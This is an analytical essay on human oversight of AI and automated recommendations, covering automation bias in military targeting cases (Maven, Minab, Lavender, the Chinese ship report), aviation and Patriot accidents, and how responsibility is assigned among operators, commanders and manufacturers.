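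Most of the benefit came from accepting good advice more often. When the AI contradicted someone's first judgement and was right, people who saw its advice adopted it 34% of the time, while the independent tie-breaker sided with it 71% of the time. The tie-breaker did worse when the AI was wrong, rejecting its answer in 47% of cases, compared with 80% for people who saw the advice. The method therefore suits tasks where the AI is usually right and its errors are not disastrous.

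When a two-pilot crew has to divert, the first officer could choose an airport before seeing the software's ranking. If that choice differed from the software's top-ranked airport, the captain would keep the authority to decide, and would use the charts and weather without knowing which airport the software had ranked first. The extra minute would seldom matter for a passenger with chest pain, but this procedure would be far too slow for a collision advisory.

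A second AI model would be cheaper than a second person. Vaccaro and colleagues had AI agents screen the papers and extract the results for their review, and used a model from a different family to check samples of the work. They warn that models from different families may still make similar errors. A second opinion can also mislead people who don't know how to interpret it. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which a dissenting second opinion made people rely less on an AI system whether or not it was right.

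Voting becomes a bad idea once the machine is much better than the people. Suppose a question has two possible answers, two pilots are each right 80% of the time, the machine is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority of the three is then right only 95.7% of the time. With these pilots, the vote beats the machine alone only if the machine is right less than about 94% of the time. A crew with a more accurate machine would do better to respond to disagreement by rechecking the weather and fuel than by voting.

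## Human approval of machine recommendations in military staffs

Pilots who doubt their software can recheck the weather and their fuel levels. A commander approving a strike or the boarding of a ship often can't recheck the evidence, because it has already passed through analysts, briefers and software. The commander still has the authority to decide, but others have mostly determined how the choice is presented.

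### Automation bias, justified reliance and deference

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on machines. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong machine advice despite having evidence against it, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem because no alert pointed to it.

An officer who knows that a system is right in 99% of similar cases has good reason to accept its output, and will occasionally be wrong as a result. This reliance becomes biased when the officer ignores evidence, for example by trusting the system just as much in a situation it was never tested on. One bad decision is therefore not enough to show automation bias.

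Deference to rank is different from automation bias. An analyst may doubt a machine's recommendation but keep quiet because a colonel has endorsed it. An experiment could separate the two by presenting the same claim as the work of a machine, a junior analyst or a senior officer. If people checked the claim less when it was attributed to the machine than to the junior analyst, without good reason to think the machine more reliable, that would suggest automation bias.

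Keating links automation bias to a pattern in which automation reduces the total number of errors but raises the share that humans cause. That pattern can arise without any bias. Suppose equipment causes 60 errors a year and people cause 40. If better equipment eliminates 50 of the equipment errors, the human share rises from 40% to 80%, although people behave as before.

### How the options shape the decision

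A commander who sees three recommended targets can reject all of them, but may never learn which target ranked fourth or consider waiting a day. Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, distinguishes arrangements in which a human directs the work with AI support from those in which AI drives it and humans handle exceptions. An organisation can drift into the AI-driven arrangement while the same people keep signing the decisions. The paper offers no data, but it suggests a useful test of asking who can change the direction of the work.

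Framing also affects which question a staff tries to answer. The United States used Palantir's command and intelligence software, the Maven Smart System, in its war with Iran. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries use such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The systems don't assess whether striking more targets will win the war. Even if every recommendation were accurate, they could distract a commander from that question, although people gave the software its purpose.

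A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds on average. Each approval may have taken longer, since several people can work at once and a staff can approve many targets before a war begins.

### The cargo of a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, the US military circulated an intelligence report stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed in September that the report was false (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

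The military had prepared to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces part of CNN's account, which relies on four anonymous sources. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were in the air. When officials examined the report more closely shortly before the operation, they found that a special operations analyst had produced it with AI's help and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

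*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives more of CNN's account of how the error spread. The analyst questioned the chatbot using intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts to reach its conclusion. The analyst also had AI write up the result in the military's usual report format, which apparently made it look like conventional intelligence.

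CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not say where the ship was going. Keating adds that it is unclear exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion, or how the error was discovered. The Pentagon had not commented when these accounts appeared. One source said the report "almost started a war", but nobody can know how China would have responded to a boarding.

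Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. That label probably fits the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it adequately. It is less apt for the officers who planned the boarding, because they apparently learned that AI was involved only when they looked into the report. Until then, they were trusting what looked like a normal product of their own intelligence service.

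### What drops out between analyst and commander

A claim can become more certain on its way up a staff without anyone lying. The wording below is invented, because the text of the ship report is not public:

| Stage | What the person passes on or receives | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to analyst | "These valves could be for enriching uranium, but chemical plants use them too" | Nothing yet, though the answer may be wrong |
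| Analyst's report | "We assess that the ship is carrying enrichment components" | The innocent explanation, and the chatbot's part in the analysis |
| Briefer | "Intelligence shows nuclear components on board" | The words "we assess", which mark a judgement |
| Commander | "Do we board before it reaches port?" | Whether the claim is true |

It is reasonable to shorten the material at each step, since commanders don't have time to read every source. But by the last step, all the options are responses to a claim that nobody has established.

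Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers left out the uncertainty in their sources even before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from. A polished report used to be at least weak evidence that an analyst had spent time on it, but it hardly is now that a chatbot can supply the polish in seconds.

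Adding more approvers helps only if they check different things. Suppose an analyst, a briefer and a commander would each independently catch half of all false claims. Together they would let through 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If the briefer and commander both assume that the analyst has checked, 50% would get through despite three approvals. CNN found that US military and intelligence organisations had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, so the briefer and commander may have little way of knowing what the analyst did.

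### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an air strike hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. Keating reports that it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In July, members of Congress demanded the results of the Pentagon's investigation (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

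The findings were still unpublished in September, when Bloomberg described them, citing officials involved in the review. Bloomberg reported flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

The outdated data are the best documented of these. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US reporting, the US had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. US intelligence analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

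A staff using only the main database could have made this mistake without any AI. Someone who compared the entry with a recent photograph would probably have questioned it.

The role of the software is disputed. Officials said that some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. Both statements could be true. The staff may have made an error of omission by counting on a check that the company had never agreed to provide, and so taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were sound.

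It is also unclear whether Maven selected the school or only passed on an old entry that people had already chosen. If it selected the school, its ranking may need correcting; otherwise, the more urgent problem is how entries get into the database and who removes them. Staffing cuts complicate the question because a headquarters with fewer analysts has more reason to rely on its software.

### Lavender in Gaza

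The dispute over Israel's Lavender system is about whether human approval was a real check on its recommendations. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* published an account based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants early in the war. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. They described their role as a "rubber stamp", although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

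The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that it met the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

These accounts contradict each other about what the software did, but they may not conflict about approval, because an army can require an independent examination that some officers complete in 20 seconds. The officers were anonymous, but several gave specific descriptions. Records of what reviewers opened, how long they spent and how often they rejected a name would be better evidence than either account.

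If the 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake. Checking that a target was male would have removed few of them, because it would not detect a man the system had mistaken for a militant. Not everyone on the list was attacked, so 3,700 is not an estimate of deaths.

### Patriot and the Vincennes

In two older cases, human approval failed for opposite reasons. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado as a missile of the kind that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

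The British inquiry into the first shootdown found causes besides trust in the computer. The classification criteria were too broad, the Tornado's identification signal had apparently failed, and the battery lacked its normal links to headquarters. The crew had also trained to recognise generic threats but not false alarms. A 2005 US Defense Science Board study concluded that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software.

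The same study reports that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles. With so many more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles, even a very low rate of misclassification could lead to a fatal mistake. The batteries still performed well against the missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success.

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the aircraft as it climbed, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and identified it as an F-14 fighter. The captain ordered the crew to fire, even though an officer had suggested that it might be a commercial flight. All 290 people on the airliner died.

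The US Navy's investigation attributed the misreading partly to stress and to the crew unconsciously distorting data to fit the attack they expected. The crew would have done better to trust the system's data, so this was not automation bias. The system's design may still have contributed, since its large displays did not make it obvious whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Adding human judgement is therefore not a reliable remedy, particularly when people already expect an attack.

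### Experiments on accepting machine advice

Case histories can't show how common automation bias is, because investigators study the decisions that went wrong. Experiments can measure it better, though few resemble the work of a military staff.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Some students also followed the aid's wrong advice even though reliable instruments contradicted it. Professional crews might respond differently because, unlike the students, they have experience with equipment failing.

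In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 participants match friendly units with enemy targets, using automation that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Correct automation sped up decisions. Incorrect automation reduced accuracy more when it recommended a choice than when it only organised the information. This suggests that a staff could limit the damage from wrong advice by having software sort the evidence without recommending a choice.

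Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those who knew most. If the same is true of officers, a short introductory course could make them more prone to automation bias. However, the researchers measured knowledge and did not assign it, so something else about the better-informed people might explain the difference.

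None of these experiments tested serving officers on a real staff, where a claim passes through several people and objecting can affect an officer's career. They show that automation bias occurs in tasks like these, but not how often it changes a commander's decision.

### What staffs would lose without machine support

Removing AI from a headquarters would also cause errors. CETaS, a research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, warned in 2024 that without AI, intelligence analysts risk "drowning in data" and missing emerging threats. The Minab strike arguably supports this, because no analyst can regularly compare thousands of old target entries with new satellite images, but software could and then pass the mismatches to a person.

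Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the Iran war largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may not have been able to keep up. If they are right, the decision to use the systems at such a pace is harder to defend than the systems themselves.

Nobody has published the error rate needed to compare Maven with the staff work it replaced. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. The Minab strike went terribly wrong, but without an audit of the war's other strikes, we can't know whether AI made such mistakes more or less common.

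### Making approval a real check

Since the Minab strike, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Keating reports that Palantir has also upgraded Maven to recheck its underlying intelligence before making recommendations.

These changes could help only if the second review uses information the first lacked. Reviewing the main database twice would not have revealed the note from 2019. The extra review may give staff another reason not to check for themselves. A safer arrangement would show the approving officer a recent, dated image of the site and the name of the person who last confirmed what the building was.

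The equivalent for the ship would have been to attach the manifest to the report and mark which statements came from a chatbot. CETaS notes that questions about bias and source validity apply to AI as much as to traditional intelligence. A commander might reasonably act on a chatbot's analysis if a specialist had compared it with the manifest. If the report doesn't mention the chatbot, the commander has no reason to ask for that comparison.

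Another common proposal is to record dissent, which lets a junior officer object without arguing with a superior in person and preserves the objection for later reviewers. But the 2019 note about Minab was also recorded, and it had no effect because it was in the wrong system. An objection can affect a decision only if it is attached to the recommendation and someone has to answer it before approval. A staff would also need to limit this process to specific factual objections, or a few cautious people could hold up every operation.

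In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) proposes human verification of lethal actions, especially where civilians are likely to die, along with after-action reports and independent boards to investigate AI failures. Investigations happen after the harm, but they can improve later decisions. Verification can prevent harm if it involves more than a formal sign-off. According to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions.

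Proper verification takes time, and how much that matters depends on the target. Spending 30 minutes on each of 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or ten hours each for 50 analysts. That is manageable for fixed buildings, which a staff can examine before a war starts and again when new images arrive. In the case of the Chinese ship, someone probably also had time to read the manifest before aircraft took off. A Patriot crew with one minute can't check this thoroughly, so the slow work has to be done beforehand, in the classification criteria and in training on false alarms.

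## Who answers for a shared decision

When a Patriot crew shoots down a friendly aircraft, the crew fires the missile, but other people designed the system and the training. When people and machines share a decision like this, it is often unclear who should answer for the deaths.

### Matching responsibility to authority

A common starting point is that responsibility should match authority. The argument runs roughly as follows:

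1. It is unfair to blame people for an outcome they could not have changed.
2. People can change an outcome only if they have authority over the actions that lead to it, and the information, time and means to use that authority.
3. Nobody should therefore be responsible for an outcome without having that authority and being able to use it.

Conversely, whoever has authority should also be responsible for the results, because people who never have to answer for them can take risks at others' expense.

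Human crews can usually keep authority and responsibility roughly together. Woods pointed out in *Cognitive Technologies* in 1985 that people who refer a problem to a human specialist generally hand over both. A machine can receive only the authority, because no court can punish it, so the responsibility stays with a human who may no longer be doing the work.

In a talk reported by Aerospace America (2026), Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, described a mismatch between authority and responsibility in US flight rules. The pilot in command can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but "cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome". This is true at any level of automation, even for a remote pilot on the ground. The sentence in the Code of Federal Regulations that makes the pilot in command directly responsible has no exception for automation's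 actions.

Speciale and Venhuizen note in *The Pilot in Command and the FARs* that the Federal Aviation Regulations often don't specify who is in command when a cockpit contains more than one pilot. In their subtitle, they write that the buck stops with the pilot in command "(almost always)".

Pritchett objects that the arrangement gives people a job they do badly. They have to watch for rare failures and then take over immediately, often in situations they seldom practise. Most automation can't detect that it is reaching its limits and alert the pilot, so the pilot has to watch it constantly.

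Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, estimated how much extra work mismatches between authority and responsibility create. They simulated three aircraft approaching Amsterdam Schiphol airport under one controller, and tested 25 arrangements by combining five ways of dividing authority between the crews and the controller with five ways of dividing responsibility. Whenever one party performed a task that another was responsible for, they added a monitoring task for the responsible party. Each party's total workload depended more on its responsibilities than on its authority.

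The result shows why automating a task may save a pilot less work than expected. If the pilot still has to answer for the task, any estimate of the work saved has to include the time spent checking it. The researchers built the monitoring into the model, though, so the result doesn't show that real pilots would do this monitoring.

### Blame for the nearest human

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes what can happen when such a system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, and this protects the reputation of the technology. Elish discusses three accidents that fit the pattern and one that doesn't:

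| Case | What the operator could know | Who took most of the early public blame | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | That something was wrong, but key readings were missing or misleading | The operators | Control-room design; managers who had left a recurring blockage unresolved |
| Air France Flight 447, 2009 | Enough to recover in principle, among confusing alarms | The pilots | Airspeed sensors with a known icing problem; poor preparation for it |
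| Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, 2018 | What was on the road, if the safety driver was looking | The safety driver | Software that misclassified the pedestrian; disabled automatic braking |
| Therac-25 radiation overdoses, mid-1980s | Almost nothing, apart from patients' reports of pain | The manufacturer | The software error was itself the main cause |

The Therac-25 accidents became public only after months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a widely reported accident, when the operator's mistake is easier to see than a design decision made years earlier.

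Certification can have the same effect. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed.

Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board, after ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost the protection that normally prevents a stall. One of the pilots raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back.

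Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that, seventeen years after the crash of Flight 447, the Paris Court of Appeal found the two companies "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each of them €225,000, the maximum. The court found that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and failed to inform crews properly, and that Air France had not trained its pilots for it. It accepted that the pilots might have made errors but said that "nothing can be held against them". In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), SNPL, France's main pilots' union, welcomed the decision, having always objected to holding the pilots alone responsible.

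The ruling isn't final. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus announced an appeal to France's highest court and pointed out that a lower court had acquitted it in 2023.

The court in effect applied the matching principle, since the pilots had authority over the aircraft but lacked the preparation to use it. That lack of preparation is a good reason to excuse them, but a weaker reason to call the companies solely responsible, because the official investigation had listed the crew's responses among the causes. Blaming a manufacturer more does not require blaming a pilot less, so both may deserve some blame.

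Elish's cases show that the pattern exists but not how common it is, because Elish chose them to illustrate it. Whether the concept applies to a case depends on how much control the operator really had. The Uber driver could have watched the road and braked, so some of the blame was fair. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors never charged Uber.

Measuring the operator's control might help decide who answers for a shared decision. Douer (2018) distinguishes the responsibility a role assigns from causal responsibility, which is the human's actual contribution to the outcome. In the earlier veto example with a machine that is right 99% of the time, the human was formally responsible for 10,000 decisions but overrode only 525. But a small contribution is not always an excuse. An officer who approves everything without reading it contributes nothing and deserves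 more blame for that.

### How a responsibility gap differs

A responsibility gap exists when a machine helps to cause a harm that someone ought to answer for, but nobody had enough knowledge and control to be fairly blamed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004 for machines that learn, whose behavior their makers may be unable to predict. In a moral crumple zone, other people deserve blame, but it falls on the operator. The two are easy to confuse because people may blame an operator when they can't find anyone better to blame.

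If automation relying on a faulty sensor pushes an aircraft's nose down and the pilot can't stop it, blaming the pilot for the crash would make the pilot a moral crumple zone. Such a crash would seldom leave a responsibility gap, because engineers chose how many sensors to use and managers chose what to tell pilots, as they did with the 737 MAX. A gap would be more plausible if the manufacturer had tested the system thoroughly and no reasonable engineer could have foreseen the failure.

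An action may need an officer's approval even when the officer cannot check the machine output behind it. Woods doubted that people in this position really have the authority to refuse. If they can only accept or reject a finished answer, they may find reasons to reject everything, or they may stop deciding and accept everything because the consequences for them of wrongly overruling the machine would be too serious. Woods called this a responsibility/authority double-bind.

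How much blame the officer deserves depends on the evidence available and the orders given. Ignoring a recent photograph in the file would be negligent. But if there was no other evidence, and a superior had ordered the staff to use the system at that pace, blaming only the officer would again create a moral crumple zone.

Someone chose the arrangement in this case, even though it looks like a gap in responsibility. The officer couldn't check the output, the developers never saw the target, and the commander relied on good test results. If the system is right 99% of the time and the officer approves 1,000 of its outputs, about ten will be wrong. Nobody could know which ten, but whoever adopted the system could have expected about that many and can answer for accepting them. If nobody knew the error rate, someone still decided to use the system without knowing it. Real gaps are therefore probably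 rarer than they first appear.

### Masters, harbour pilots and remote ships

Ship captains have long relied on the judgement of harbour pilots, local experts who board a ship and direct its course and speed through difficult waters. Under international watchkeeping rules, the captain still has a duty to keep the ship safe while a pilot is aboard. In Britain, the Pilotage Act 1987 leaves the owner and captain liable even where the law requires them to take a pilot. The Panama Canal is an exception because its pilots take control of the ship's navigation.

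A master in an unfamiliar harbour may have little basis for overruling the pilot, like an officer given an output that can't be checked. But the master can ask for the plan beforehand, follow the ship's position on the chart and question anything odd. The pilot can also be at fault. After the container ship Cosco Busan hit a San Francisco bridge in fog in 2007, US investigators faulted both the pilot, whose medication had impaired his thinking, and the master, who had supervised him poorly. If software had given the directions, the master would have been the only person there to blame.

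In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. The code is meant to make these ships as safe as conventional ones (IMO, 2026). The master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when not on board, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

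According to Leite Neves da Luz in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, a ship's master may work from a remote operations centre on land, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, with only one responsible at a time, and each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over. The people supervising the ship should be able to understand and verify the decisions of its systems. The means of overriding automatic navigation should be simple, immediately available and independent of the system it overrides.

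Leite Neves da Luz thinks the main danger is a "capability gap", in which a master is responsible for a ship without the information, time, authority or means to command it. For example, masters have a duty to help people in distress at sea, but a master on land can't do so if the ship has no equipment that can get people out of the water without a crew. One centre may also serve several ships, so its staff could have to handle alerts from more than one at once.

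The code asks for records of automated decisions and remote operations, and for ships to keep their data for at least 30 days. An investigator could then find out whether the master had a realistic chance to intervene, which a fair judgement of blame would depend on.

The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary, and it doesn't settle who is legally liable after an accident. The IMO's safety committee is due to plan a trial phase in December 2026. Work on a mandatory version would begin in 2028, and that version would enter into force in January 2032.

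### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to move liability to the companies that make or operate the system. They can change the design and the training, and they can usually afford to compensate victims. This also helps with what Elish, following the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a complex system that no individual seems responsible. A court can hold a company liable without identifying a guilty engineer. But €225,000 is a trivial sum for Airbus, so the conviction probably matters more for its reputation than its finances. And if makers paid for every accident, operators would have less reason to train their crews well.

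Another remedy is to give the human real power to refuse, which requires notice, independent grounds, time and standing. Woods recommended treating a machine's output as evidence for the person's own decision, not as an answer to accept or reject. Pritchett wants automation to announce what it is doing and why, and to signal that it needs help as it nears its limits. The approving officer would need to be able to send a target back without harming their career. However, exercising this power takes time, so it does not help a pilot with two seconds to act, and vetoing a very accurate machine can make results worse.

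The duty to answer for a decision can also shrink when a person has less control over it, which fits Inagaki and Sheridan's doubts about blaming people who had no time to act. The pilot with the faulty sensor would then answer for preflight checks and for following procedures, but not for what the automation did while the pilot couldn't stop it. The approving officer would answer for any checks that were possible.

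Relieving the operator of the duty to keep watch is the fairest remedy for the operator, but someone else must then take on that duty. It also creates an incentive to hand over control just before things go wrong. A driver might switch on the automation to escape blame, or a manufacturer might design it to switch itself off moments before a crash. To prevent this, responsibility should pass to the new controller only once they have had a fair chance to take over, which is close to how the IMO code treats a change of master.

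### Keeping one commander answerable

Some would reply that one person should answer for the whole operation, even if they control only part of it. Otherwise each member may leave a job to the others, as the two pilots short of fuel in Africa did. A captain who must answer for the entire flight has a reason to ask about the parts nobody else is looking after, and can refuse to take off.

Partial control can also prevent a lot of harm. Pritchett points out that technical malfunctions occur on about 20% of normal commercial flights and that pilots usually deal with them quietly. Accident reports leave out these successes, so they understate how useful the human in command is.

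Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines can't answer to society in a way that serves justice. Accountability need not mean blame. A commander may have to explain a failure, report it honestly and help to put it right without having done anything wrong. The stricter Australian standard, under which commanders answer even for what they didn't know about, therefore need not contradict the idea that people shouldn't be blamed for what they couldn't change.

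Newspapers, employers and courts often treat the person who has to answer for a decision as the person at fault. A single commander is therefore worth keeping only if holding that person accountable doesn't excuse everyone else. In a military headquarters, the commander who adopted the targeting system could answer for its overall record, including the errors everyone expected. The officer approving each target would answer for the checks that were possible in the time available, and the manufacturer for defects it knew about and didn't disclose.
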